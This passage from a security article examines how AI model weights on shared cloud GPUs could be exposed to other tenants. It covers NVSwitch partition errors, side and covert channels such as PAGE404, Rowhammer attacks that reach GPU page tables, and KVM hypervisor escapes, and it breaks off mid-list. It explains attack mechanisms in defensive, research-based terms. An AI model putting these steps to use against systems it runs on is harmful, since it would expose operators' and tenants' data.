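Nvidia and outside researchers disagree about which leaks count as security problems. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported the leaks they found, Nvidia acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attacks don't require tenants to share that connection. Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing, which Gu, Levine and colleagues cite, lists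 cache side channels as mitigated and includes MIG among the supported configurations.

These shared components expose timing and activity, which can reveal what kind of model a neighbouring tenant is running or roughly how long its prompts are. None of them has let one tenant read another's GPU memory directly.

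## What changes when a model spans several GPUs?

A trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights needs at least eight H200s. A common method is to give each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs process their slices in parallel, then combine their partial results before starting the next layer. The weights stay in place, but the partial results cross between GPUs many times for each piece of text.

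PCIe is slow for this much traffic, so Nvidia's servers for large models connect the GPUs with NVLink. An H100 has 18 NVLinks, which together carry 450 GB/s in each direction, about seven times as much as its PCIe connection. A GPU in MIG mode can't exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink.

NVLink also lets a program on one GPU read another GPU's memory directly, which is called *peer-to-peer* access. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, traced such a read on a DGX-1, an older Nvidia server with eight P100 GPUs. The request crosses NVLink to the second GPU, which finds the data in its own L2 cache or memory and sends it back. The CPU takes no part, so neither the nested page tables nor the IOMMU can block the request. At full speed, a tenant who gained peer-to-peer access to a neighbour's H100 could copy 70 GB of weights in about 0.16 seconds.

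Under passthrough, the page tables on the requesting GPU don't protect a neighbouring tenant, because the requesting tenant's own driver writes them. Protection between tenants therefore depends on which GPUs the links connect and who can change those connections.

### Switches and the Fabric Manager

The DGX-1's GPUs were connected directly to one another. Newer servers connect them through NVSwitch chips, whose routing tables determine which GPUs can communicate. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 board, the HGX H100, has four of these switches, and the B200 version has two.

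According to Nvidia's Fabric Manager guide, Fabric Manager is a privileged program that helps control the switches connecting the GPUs. It sets up the links and divides the GPUs into *partitions*, groups whose members may use peer-to-peer access over NVLink. On B200 boards, a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, writes the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager configures the GPUs' side and manages the partitions.

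These programs don't need to read the weights, but they control which GPUs share a partition. If they put a stranger's GPU in the wrong partition, that GPU may be able to read the weights. Nvidia supports three arrangements for VMs, which differ in who controls the partitions.

| Arrangement | Who sets the partitions | What a wrong or malicious setting could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full passthrough: one VM gets all the GPUs and switches | The guest, which runs Fabric Manager itself | Nothing to other tenants while the VM runs, since no one else is on the switches |
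| Shared NVSwitch: a service VM controls the switches for several tenants | The hypervisor picks a partition, and the service VM sets it up | One tenant's GPU memory to another tenant's GPU |
| vGPU: the host controls the switches | The host, which also runs the vGPU Manager | One tenant's GPU memory to another tenant's vGPU |

The last column concerns other tenants, since a malicious host can already read GPU memory without changing the partitions.

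### One VM with all the GPUs and switches

When one VM has the whole board, the guest's Fabric Manager connects all eight GPUs at full speed. The hypervisor resets the GPUs and switches before starting the VM and again after it shuts down. This arrangement adds the least host software for a model that fills the server.

Full passthrough is harder to secure when a VM gets only some of the GPUs on a board. On an A100 board, which has six switches, a four-GPU VM gets three of them and a two-GPU VM gets one. But every switch has links to all eight GPUs, so one VM's switches also connect to GPUs assigned to other VMs. The hypervisor has to block those links on both the GPUs and the switches.

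Alice's guest controls her switches, so it could try to turn the links back on. The hypervisor therefore intercepts her CPU's writes to the switches' registers and filters out the forbidden ones. It must also stop her other devices from reaching those registers. Otherwise, she could program a GPU to write to a switch by DMA, bypassing the filter. Nvidia recommends leaving the switches out of the IOMMU mappings for her GPUs and ensuring that no other device she controls can reach them. A PCIe switch with ACS turned off could let her devices reach them anyway.

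The smaller VMs also lose speed. A two-GPU VM on an A100 board can use only two of the 12 NVLinks on each GPU. For H100 boards, the guide's table of supported configurations lists only VMs with one GPU or all eight. The hypervisor must disable the single GPU's links before its VM starts.

### A service VM that controls the switches

Nvidia recommends a second arrangement, called *shared NVSwitch*. A small, permanently running *service VM* controls all the switches and hosts Fabric Manager. Guests get GPUs by passthrough but can't see the switches. In a two-GPU VM on an A100 board, each GPU then gets all 12 of its links.

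The default partition list for an H100 board has one partition of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. To start Alice's VM, the hypervisor picks a partition and sends Fabric Manager a request to activate it. Fabric Manager rejects the request if another active partition is using any of the same GPUs. Otherwise, it programs the switches to deny access to GPUs outside the partition, and the hypervisor then starts the VM.

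The hypervisor can still assign the wrong GPUs. On H100 boards, Fabric Manager identifies each GPU by its position on the board, while the hypervisor attaches it to a VM by its PCIe address, so the hypervisor has to keep its own table matching the two. Suppose Alice should get GPUs 1 to 4 and Bob 5 to 8, but the table swaps 4 and 5. Both partitions activate normally, and Bob receives GPU 4, which can communicate with GPUs 1 to 3, where Alice's weights are stored. Bob's driver writes GPU 4's page tables, so he could send read requests to those GPUs, and the switches would deliver them. The guide doesn't describe any check by the receiving GPU that would reject these requests.

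An accidental swap would probably be noticed quickly, because neither tenant's four GPUs could all communicate with each other and their models might not start. A tenant looking for such mistakes would have little time to exploit one, but copying the weights takes less than a second.

Nvidia's nvswitch-audit tool reads the routing tables from the hardware and prints how many links connect each pair of GPUs. Nvidia recommends running it whenever a partition starts or stops. It would catch a partition that Fabric Manager had set up wrongly, but not the swapped GPUs, because the switches' tables would be correct in that case. The tool doesn't work on B200 boards, so their operators need another way to check.

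An operator can replace the default partitions by pointing Fabric Manager to a custom file. Anyone who can edit that file or send commands to Fabric Manager can influence which tenants' GPUs are connected. If Fabric Manager crashes, the active VMs keep running. After it restarts in recovery mode, the hypervisor has 60 seconds to supply a list of active partitions, and Fabric Manager then enables routing for those partitions.

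The service VM has less power than the host: the hypervisor confines it like any other VM, so it can't read other guests' RAM. An attacker who took over the service VM would probably need a cooperating tenant to read the weights through a GPU.

How much a tenant can do to the service VM depends on the GPU generation. On A100 boards, the hypervisor attaches the GPUs to the service VM before each rental to set up their links, then moves them to the guest without another reset. A compromised service VM could tamper with a GPU while it is attached. On H100 and later boards, the service VM never receives the GPUs. GPUs in the guests send it special packets over NVLink, partly because a newer feature that computes inside the switches needs settings that vary with each guest's work. This removes the service VM's access to the GPUs, but Fabric Manager now accepts input from tenants, so a bug in its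 packet handling could let a tenant change the boundaries.

Providers also add their own code to this arrangement. OpenNebula, a cloud platform, manages the partitions through a service VM on each server. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes how the hypervisor in VMware's vSphere calls Fabric Manager's functions for finding and activating partitions. According to Nvidia's *Known Limitations*, operators who want to split a server between two four-GPU VMs need to write custom client software. That software is part of the trusted computing base, and customers have no standard version to inspect.

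### vGPUs on a shared fabric

In the vGPU arrangement, Fabric Manager runs on the host beside the vGPU Manager. The switches initially block all communication between GPUs. Before starting a VM, the host activates a partition and gives Fabric Manager a list of the VFs that the VM will use. The host must do this even for a VM with one vGPU.

Only one VF at a time can use a GPU's NVLinks, and Nvidia doesn't support peer-to-peer access between VMs. But if the host lists the wrong VF, another tenant's vGPU could receive links into Alice's partition. Nvidia supports NVLink for time-sliced vGPUs on boards from the A100 to the B300, but not for MIG-backed vGPUs.

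Every component that enforces a boundary now runs on the host, so a tenant who breaks into the host through the vGPU Manager also gains control of the switches. The service VM keeps managing the GPUs separate from managing the switches.

### What the links reveal to a neighbour

Partitions control which GPUs can read each other's memory, but neighbours may still learn something from the traffic. NVBleed (2025), a set of attacks on NVLink, measures how much transfers that share a link slow each other down and reads the GPU performance counters that record how much data crosses each link. The researchers tested the attacks on a DGX-1 with P100s and on a Google Cloud server with eight V100s.

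They first built covert channels between two cooperating programs on different GPUs. In the timing version, one program creates congestion to signal a bit and the other detects it from the delay. This channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. At that rate, a program that already had a 70 GB model would need about three months to send it out. *Beyond the Bridge* (2025) reports a similar channel that carried 33 kilobits per second.

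The side-channel attacks need no help from the victim. A spy reads the counters repeatedly and trains a classifier to recognise patterns in the traffic. Within one machine, NVBleed distinguished 18 scientific and deep-learning programs with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. NVBleed also identified which 3D character the victim was drawing in Blender, a graphics program, with an F1 score of 91.56%.

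The Blender attack also worked between two VMs on Google Cloud. The spy in one VM had no access to the victim's GPU memory, but it identified which character the other VM was drawing, with a score above 88%.

NVBleed recovers traffic patterns but not weights. The counters record how much data moved and when, but not its contents, and the weights don't move between GPUs while a model is running. An attacker might learn which kind of model a neighbour serves or when it is busy. The V100 is also several generations old, and the attack may work differently, or not at all, on servers that divide their GPUs with NVSwitch partitions.

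The researchers suggest restricting access to the counters and giving programs a less precise clock. Neither Nvidia nor Google appears to have responded publicly. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, but that is hard to reconcile with the Google Cloud result.

The attack by Dutta and colleagues reveals more detail but needs more access. Their spy program runs on another GPU. It allocates memory on the victim's GPU, fills parts of that GPU's L2 cache and measures which parts the victim displaces. Dutta and colleagues used this method to identify the victim's program and the number of neurons in one layer of a small neural network. They also built a covert channel that carried 3.95 MB/s, enough to move a 70 GB model in about five hours. Correct partitions should stop this attack between tenants, because the spy first needs peer-to-peer access to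 the victim's GPU.

### Network cards that read GPU memory

A model that spans several servers also needs a network. With GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), a network card reads and writes GPU memory over PCIe without copying the data through the CPU or guest RAM. Nvidia lists GPUDirect RDMA as a feature of vGPUs too.

GPUDirect RDMA brings the network card into the trusted computing base. In the instructions for full passthrough, Nvidia notes that other GPUs and the switches don't need to reach a GPU over PCIe, but that network cards must be able to reach it for GPUDirect RDMA. The host therefore has to open a path to GPU memory that it could otherwise keep closed. If the guest uses a VF of a shared network card, the card's firmware and its PF driver on the host both help determine whose requests take that path.

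The guest also has to trust the remote server with any memory it shares. A program that uses RDMA normally registers a range of memory and gives the other server a key to it. That server can then read the range without involving the guest's CPU, so the guest's ordinary logs won't record the reads. Serving software can limit what the other server can read by registering only the buffers that hold partial results. If it registers the weights, perhaps so that a new server can copy them quickly, the key becomes nearly as sensitive as the model.

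### Partitions across a whole rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink beyond a single server. According to Nvidia, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that connect all 72 GPUs. A trillion-parameter model might use two compute trays, so one rack could serve nine customers, each running a model of that size.

The compute hosts no longer set the partitions. In Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management*, the administrator sets them by logging in to a lead switch, which runs its own operating system and the control software. That software, the NMX-Controller, includes the subnet manager and a rack-wide version of Fabric Manager, according to Nvidia's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*. Other management programs can send the controller commands over the network. The GB300 NVL72, the next version of the rack, keeps the same kinds of partition.

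This better protects a tenant whose neighbour's host is compromised, because an attacker who controls the hypervisor on one compute tray can't use it to move that tray's GPUs into another tenant's partition. The provider still controls the partition boundaries, but through different machines and possibly different administrators. But an attacker who takes over the lead switch could change them for all 72 GPUs instead of the eight on one board.

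The rack is also more open by default. It starts with all 72 GPUs in one partition, whereas a vGPU host starts with communication between GPUs blocked. To divide the rack in two, Nvidia's example deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds 36 GPUs to each. The GPUs then need a reset, because in the example some still showed the deleted partition's number until the administrator reset them. Nvidia doesn't explain whether the switches enforce the new boundaries before the reset, so an operator shouldn't admit tenants until every GPU reports its new partition.

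A partition doesn't protect the trays within it from each other. If Alice's model spans two trays, an attacker who controls the host of one might use its GPUs to read weights on the other. Spreading a model over more trays therefore increases the number of hosts its owner has to trust.

Nvidia says many operators don't need hardware partitions because job-scheduling software and *IMEX*, a service that lets GPUs on different trays share memory, often provide enough isolation. According to Nvidia, IMEX runs in the operating system of every compute tray, and the Slurm job scheduler can use it to separate jobs in the driver. This approach may suit a company whose teams run jobs on operating systems the company manages. It is a weak boundary between customers who control their own operating systems, because each customer could alter the software that is supposed to restrict it.

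Some tenants can also request changes to partitions. Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning* describes management software called NICo, which lets tenants group their GPUs into logical partitions without knowing the rack's layout. The operator connects NICo to the rack's controllers and loads the map that matches GPUs to machines. NICo must check that each request covers only the requesting tenant's GPUs. An error in the map could connect one customer's GPUs to another's, as it could on a single server.

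## What can another tenant read, infer or corrupt without breaking into the host?

Correct page tables, partitions and switch settings stop a tenant from addressing a neighbour's memory. The tenant may still be able to read data that an earlier program left on the chip, work out what a neighbour is running, receive hidden signals from a program in the neighbour's environment, or flip bits in memory it has no permission to use. Researchers have demonstrated all four attacks on real GPUs, but some bring an attacker much closer to a model's weights than others.

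### Data left on the chip

If nobody clears GPU memory between tenants, the next tenant may be able to read the previous one's entire model. Tenants who take turns on a running GPU leave smaller amounts of data in its registers and in the fast memory beside its compute units. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* notes that GPUs have historically lacked the safeguards that make leftover data hard to exploit on CPUs.

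The best-known case is LeftoverLocals, which Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed in January 2024. GPU programs often copy the data they are working on into fast memory that programmers call local memory. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, nothing cleared this memory before the next program ran, so an attacker's program could read what the previous one had left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the leak to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user of the same machine. They did not find the leak on Nvidia's GPUs.

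Local memory can also hold fragments of model weights, but the attack recovered text rather than a model. AMD has since added an optional driver feature that clears registers and local memory between jobs. Gu, Levine and colleagues point out that attacks like this one don't work between MIG instances because the instances don't share the parts of the chip involved.

### Inferring what a neighbour is running

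In a side-channel attack, a spy learns about a victim from the victim's effect on something they share. The spy usually times its own work and looks for delays. Much of the recent research concerns MIG, where Nvidia makes its strongest promises of isolation.

An early attack on MIG, from 2023, used the last-level TLB, a buffer of address translations that instances share on Ampere GPUs. The attacker fills the buffer with its own translations, waits, and then checks which ones the victim has pushed out. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, this let an attacker identify the victim's image-recognition network, but only while the victim was loading it. Nvidia says it has mitigated this leak on Hopper, so later attacks on MIG have had to find other shared parts. In attacks between VMs, researchers used the TLBs of virtualized Nvidia GPUs to reveal hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike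 2 and identify websites that a victim visited.

#### Listening for memory barriers

*Behind Bars* shows that a spy can follow a neighbour's work on an H100 through memory barriers, whose effects cross MIG's cache partitions. Gu, Levine and colleagues had a program in one instance time its own reads every 0.2 milliseconds. When a neighbour launched work on the GPU, the resulting barriers slowed those reads by about 0.7%. Ordinary reads varied too much to reveal such a small change reliably, so the researchers used a special form of the read instruction that gave steady timings and that Nvidia doesn't appear to document.

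Language models launch GPU work frequently, and the timing pattern differs from model to model. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launched work about 19,000 times in one test run. A classifier trained on 300 traces from each of 20 models, recorded with varying prompts, identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%.

A spy could also use the traces to measure the length of the answers. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one *token* (about three-quarters of an English word) at a time. Launches come less often while the model processes the prompt, so the spy can see when the answer begins and time it. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the spy got the exact length 97.4% of the time. Prompt lengths were harder to measure, and for Llama 3.2 1B the prompt stage was too short to be useful.

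A spy who knows both lengths can guess at the task, since a summary usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

These length measurements assume that the victim handles one request at a time. When a server processes several at once, the spy can see when answers finish but can't tell which prompt each belongs to. Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for light loads, where single requests are common. That may be true of a personal assistant, but a company serving many customers from one instance would normally batch requests to get far more work out of the GPU.

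The attack worked on the H100 and H200. But on the older A100 and A30, launching work doesn't trigger the barriers, so a spy would learn something only from a victim that often copied or freed GPU memory.

The signal is weaker on Blackwell, but Nvidia gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper. The researchers also notified AMD, whose MI300X can be divided in a similar way, though they had no hardware to test this. AMD investigated and said it would advise customers to follow existing best practices against side channels.

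#### PAGE404

PAGE404 (Nazaraliyev et al., October 2026) exploits the page-migration counters and the driver that MIG tenants in containers share on the GH200. After the GPU reads a region of the server's RAM 256 times, a counter alerts the driver, which moves a 64 KB page from that region into GPU memory.

The paper's main side channel uses the shared driver. The spy triggers a migration of one of its own pages and counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves, normally 20 to 30. If the victim is also using the driver heavily, the page takes longer to move. The spy repeats this thousands of times per second and gives the pattern of delays to a classifier.

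| What the spy tried to learn | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model the victim ran | 20 models | About 94% accuracy |
| Which GPU program the victim ran | 25 of Nvidia's sample programs | About 94% accuracy |
| Which CPU program the victim ran | 25 standard benchmarks | About 89% accuracy |
| Total length of prompt and answer | 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B | Off by 4.6 tokens on average |

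The third row is the most surprising because the victim didn't use the GPU. Moving a page requires a lock on a program's memory map, and programs that frequently allocate or free memory can delay the move.

The error of 4.6 tokens is for the prompt and answer together. These totals ranged from 23 to 146 tokens in the 20 tests, so the estimate would distinguish a one-line reply from a paragraph but would not give an exact count. The victim again handled one request at a time, and it wrote only about three tokens per second (128 in about 39 seconds), which gave the spy plenty of time to measure each one.

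Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested whether a spy could train its classifier on one provider's machine and use it on another's. They trained it on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tried it on one rented from Lambda, a commercial cloud, with different driver versions. Accuracy for the 20 models fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

Another side channel uses the counters themselves. It identified which of ten GPU programs was running with about 94% accuracy, but only after the researchers had changed those programs to keep their data in server RAM. The counters record little when a model fits in GPU memory, but a model that leaves some of its weights in server RAM would be more exposed.

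Nvidia said it didn't treat these leaks as a security issue because they are coarse-grained and because untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The second reason doesn't rule out the leaks, since the tests worked between two instances on one GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that on systems with several GH200s, tenants could still delay each other through the driver and their memory operations.

"Coarse-grained" fairly describes what they demonstrated, though they also outline a finer attack that would estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim read a region of memory. Nvidia's position is reasonable for an owner worried only about stolen weights, but less reassuring to a company that has promised its customers that nobody can observe how they use its model.

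Giving each tenant a VM with its own driver would remove the shared driver that PAGE404 uses, but Nvidia doesn't offer vGPUs on the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think similar delays might then appear in the vGPU Manager, but they haven't tested this. They also cite MIGraine, a 2026 attack by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida that uses page faults to leak information between MIG instances, even when each belongs to a separate vGPU.

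#### Why timing doesn't reveal the weights

Even with better measurements, a spy could not use these attacks to copy a model. The spy sees when the GPU starts work, how long it takes and when it moves data, all of which depend mainly on the model's structure and the length of the text. Multiplying by a weight of 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7, so two models with the same structure and completely different weights would produce nearly the same trace.

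Each classifier can also choose only from a list of models that the attacker has already recorded, which would not include a company's unreleased model. The largest model on PAGE404's list has about three billion parameters. A thief could still use the attack to find out which shared GPUs run language models and are worth more effort.

### Hidden signalling

A covert channel through the GPU can carry data, but it needs a sender inside the victim's VM or container. The sender could be a tampered software package that the serving program loads, which can then read the weights directly. The channel matters when the owner has blocked or closely monitors the network, because otherwise the package could send the weights over the internet.

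PAGE404's faster channel uses the migration counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that these form eight sets of 32. When a set is full, tracking a new region pushes out an old counter. To receive a bit, the spy does the following:

1. It reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, so that the page is about to move.
2. It waits briefly. To send a 1, the sender reads enough memory to push out the spy's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
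3. The spy makes the last few reads. If the page moves, the bit was 0. If it stays, the counter had to start again and the bit was 1.

Neither program has access to the physical addresses of its memory, which determine the counters it uses. The attack gets around this by using 512 MB pages, each of which covers all 256 counters. With one set of counters, the channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. With two sets, it carried 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors. A version that signals by delaying the driver reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but worked in only about half of the runs.

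The channel in *Behind Bars* is slower. The sender launches work on the GPU to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its own reads. Gu, Levine and colleagues measured a peak of 1,570 bits per second on the H100, after allowing for errors. With two other busy programs on the GPU, the rate fell to between 770 and 930.

The table below gives the time needed to send a 256-bit key and the 8-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which take up 70 GB.

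| Channel | Bits per second | 70 GB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration counters, two sets | 15,500 | 418 days | 17 milliseconds |
| Migration counters, one set | 8,500 | 763 days | 30 milliseconds |
| Migration delay | 8,100 | 800 days | 32 milliseconds |
| Memory barriers | 1,570 | 11 years | 163 milliseconds |

The fastest channel carries 15,500 bits per second, so sending 70 GB (560 billion bits) through it would take 418 days. Error correction adds to that time. In the standard formula that Gu, Levine and colleagues use, a channel with raw rate *R* and error rate *e* can carry at most *R* × (1 − *H*(*e*)) useful bits per second, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). With 5% errors, *H* is about 0.29, which leaves roughly 11,000 useful bits per second and raises the total to about 586 days.

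The attacker would have to keep both programs running on the same GPU for all that time, and the owner would probably have replaced the model before the transfer finished. A 7 GB model would take about six weeks at the raw rate, which is more practical for a patient attacker.

Keys are a much bigger problem because all of these channels can send one in a fraction of a second. Their low speed therefore doesn't protect the weights from a thief who already has the encrypted file. The owner can reduce the risk by having the serving program erase the key from guest RAM as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

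Other shared parts of the GPU can carry signals. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found channels between MIG instances that rely on changes in the GPU's memory speed. *NVBleed* describes a channel between whole GPUs that uses NVLink and has a higher rate.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each MIG instance its own group of counters and isolating the driver's work for each tenant. Only Nvidia can make the hardware change. Tenants can respond to the barrier attack by adding random barriers or combining many short pieces of GPU work into fewer long ones. The added barriers considerably slow the program's own reads and writes, and combining the work takes a lot of engineering.

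### Corrupting memory with Rowhammer

Rowhammer attacks exploit a weakness in DRAM, the type of chip used for both server RAM and GPU memory. DRAM stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly opening one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. The attacker reads only its own memory, so page tables don't prevent the damage.

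Attackers have used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, against CPUs for about a decade. In 2025, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar) demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete GPU, an RTX A6000, and used the flipped bits to make AI models less accurate. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, which is cheaper than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an A100 or H100.

Flipping a single bit can ruin a model. In FP16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The flip does not let the attacker read the model.

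#### From damage to read access

Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer, target the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. The attacker gets page tables placed in memory rows that are easy to corrupt. Flipping a bit in one entry then makes it point to another page table. The attacker can edit that table to reach any location in GPU memory, including another program's weights. The altered entries can also point to the server's RAM, which gives the attacker a way to take over the host.

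Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped these Rowhammer attacks. The GPU stores extra bits with the data, which let it repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia told customers to make sure ECC was on in response to GPUHammer. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' estimate that ECC slows an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory, or 3 GB of its 48 GB.

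*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later overcame this protection by flipping far more bits. GDDR6 chips defend themselves by looking for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshing the rows next to them. Earlier attackers hid the rows they used to cause bit flips among decoys, which they opened equally often and which took up most of their time. Lin and colleagues found that the chips step in only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which let them open the rows that cause flips up to 6.6 times as often and still use decoys to avoid detection. They also spread repeated reads across different groups of GPU threads, because the GPU otherwise merges the reads into one.

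The figures below are all for the A6000. The bit-flip counts are with ECC off.

| Attack | Flipped bits per GB | What the attacker gains | Does it work with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Damage to models | No |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Access to all GPU memory, and to the host if its IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Access to all GPU memory and the host, even with the IOMMU on | No |
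| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Access to all GPU memory, and to the host if its IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Access to all GPU memory and the host, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |

The A5000 was even more vulnerable, with about 377,000 flipped bits per GB. With ECC off, GPUThor could take over the host in at most 1.2 minutes on all four card models tested. The same attack using GPUHammer's method took between seven minutes and 22 hours. Three of the four cards were in a cloud where customers could not turn ECC on.

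#### How GPUThor gets past error correction

Lin and colleagues tested ECC on their own A6000, with no other tenant on the card. Hammering four memory banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour. It also produced one three-bit error, which ECC handled as a single-bit error by flipping a fourth bit, leaving all four wrong without raising an alarm.

The GPU stops all programs when it detects an error, but this took about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program could use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions that made this possible. The researchers had already put the second page table where they predicted the corrupted entry would point. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

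The ten-millisecond window limits how much an attacker can steal directly. At 25 GB/s, a realistic speed for the A6000's link to the server, an attacker can copy about 250 MB in that time, so stealing a 7 GB model would take 28 successful attacks, with a GPU reset after each. But on a server with its IOMMU off, the attack took less than one millisecond to gain full control of the host, and that control lasted after the GPU crashed. The undetected triple error had no time limit and gave control of the host even with the IOMMU on, but it was much rarer, with only one found in the four banks tested.

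An attacker can also use the detected errors to disrupt service. On these cards, each error stops every tenant's work until someone resets the GPU. Lin and colleagues estimate that one error an hour would make a server unavailable 22.7% of the time. The A100 and later data-center GPUs can confine such an error to the program that triggered it.

#### Which GPUs are at risk, and Nvidia's reply

Whether a Rowhammer attack works depends heavily on the type of memory. GPUThor flipped bits on all four GDDR6 cards from the Ampere generation, but not on any of the GPUs tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The Hacker News reports that GPUHammer doesn't affect the H100 and RTX 5090 because their memory chips have built-in error correction. Lin and colleagues are less confident about such protection, since other researchers have defeated it on DDR5, a type of server RAM.

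OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarizes the advice Nvidia updated in August 2026. Nvidia still recommends turning on ECC, but now also tells operators to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how tenants share GPUs, and use data-center products where they need more assurance. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Given the attack through the triple error, "substantially limit" is more accurate.

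Monitoring can miss attacks as well. According to Lin and colleagues, the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the GPU's system for retiring faulty rows doesn't react to errors that ECC fails to detect. Attackers can also read the counter without special permission to learn when they have flipped a bit.

### Has anyone copied a model across a vGPU or MIG boundary?

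None of the papers cited here recovers a large model's weights across a vGPU or MIG boundary. Rowhammer comes closest, because it can give an attacker read access to all of a GPU's memory without help from the victim. On a GPU whose tenants share one driver and take turns, that would include every tenant's weights. How far it would reach under other arrangements is a matter of inference:

- *Passthrough.* A tenant with a whole GPU already controls its page tables, so corrupting them gives the tenant no new access to other customers. An untrusted program inside the VM could still use the attack to take over that VM and its model.
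- *MIG.* Each GPU instance has its own memory channels, so Alice's rows should not be next to Bob's, and hammering hers should not affect his. Many of the GPUs that offer MIG also use HBM.
- *Time-sliced vGPUs.* Tenants' memory may sit in neighbouring rows. If Nvidia's second layer of translation works like Intel's, a corrupted page table in Alice's guest would still lead only to her own share of GPU memory. She would have to corrupt the second layer too. Intel keeps those tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer might reach them.

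There is the least evidence about time-sliced vGPUs on GDDR6 cards. The A10, for example, is a data-center card that supports vGPUs and is from the same Ampere generation as the cards GPUThor attacked. OSG notes that it uses GDDR6 but Nvidia doesn't list it as confirmed vulnerable. An operator who rents out shares of such a card can't take the lack of a published attack as evidence that the card is safe, because the only Ampere GDDR6 cards the researchers tested were workstation models.

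## How have tenants broken through to the host?

A tenant who takes over the host can read every other tenant's weights without breaking the GPU's own isolation. Rowhammer can give a tenant this control, but most known attacks exploit ordinary bugs in host software that accepts requests from tenants. Each method of attaching a GPU exposes different host software to tenants.

| Arrangement | Host software that handles a tenant's requests | Most serious published flaw |
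|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | The hypervisor, QEMU and VFIO | KVM flaws that let a guest read and write the host's memory |
| SR-IOV on Intel or AMD GPUs | The same, plus the vendor's PF driver | The same KVM flaws, and apparently none in the PF drivers |
| vGPU, including MIG-backed vGPU | The same as passthrough, plus the vGPU Manager | A guest-triggered overflow in the vGPU Manager that might let the guest run code there |
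| MIG instances in containers on the server | The host's kernel, the Nvidia driver and Nvidia's container toolkit | A toolkit flaw that let a malicious container image run code as root on the host |

Public databases give each security flaw a CVE number, and most also give it a severity score out of 10.

### Escapes through the hypervisor

Passthrough needs no GPU driver on the host, but it still needs a hypervisor. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in KVM found by Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security. Researchers used it to read about 127 GB of a server's memory from inside a single VM rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean. They also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory on a server of their own.

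The flaw affects AMD servers that allow nested virtualization, in which a VM runs its own VMs. When an inner VM stopped in a certain way, KVM left the outer VM relying on a page table that KVM had already deleted. The kernel could then reuse the table's memory for data the outer VM controlled, and the CPU would treat that data as the table that limits which memory the outer VM can reach. This is a *use-after-free* bug, in which software keeps using memory after releasing it.

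On a shared server, the exposed RAM could include other tenants' staged weights and decryption keys. The flaw might also expose weights in GPU memory, because the nested page tables control access to the GPUs' BARs too. A guest that can forge entries in those tables could presumably map the BAR1 addresses of a neighbour's GPU and read whatever memory is accessible through them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

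An attacker needs root access inside a VM, which most cloud customers have in the VMs they rent. The attack also requires an AMD host with nested virtualization turned on, and these two conditions rule out more servers than the first. Intel hosts don't have the flaw, and many of the providers that Terra surveyed had not turned on nested virtualization for AMD. But operators who never chose a setting may be exposed, because KVM allows nested virtualization on AMD by default, according to the kernel team's record of the flaw as cited in KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*.

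This was the latest of at least five KVM escapes that became public between July and November 2026:

- Kim (2026), in *Januscape*, reported a use-after-free that affects both Intel and AMD hosts.
- In August, Kim disclosed Zapscape, which The Hacker News (2026) says can run commands on the host as root.
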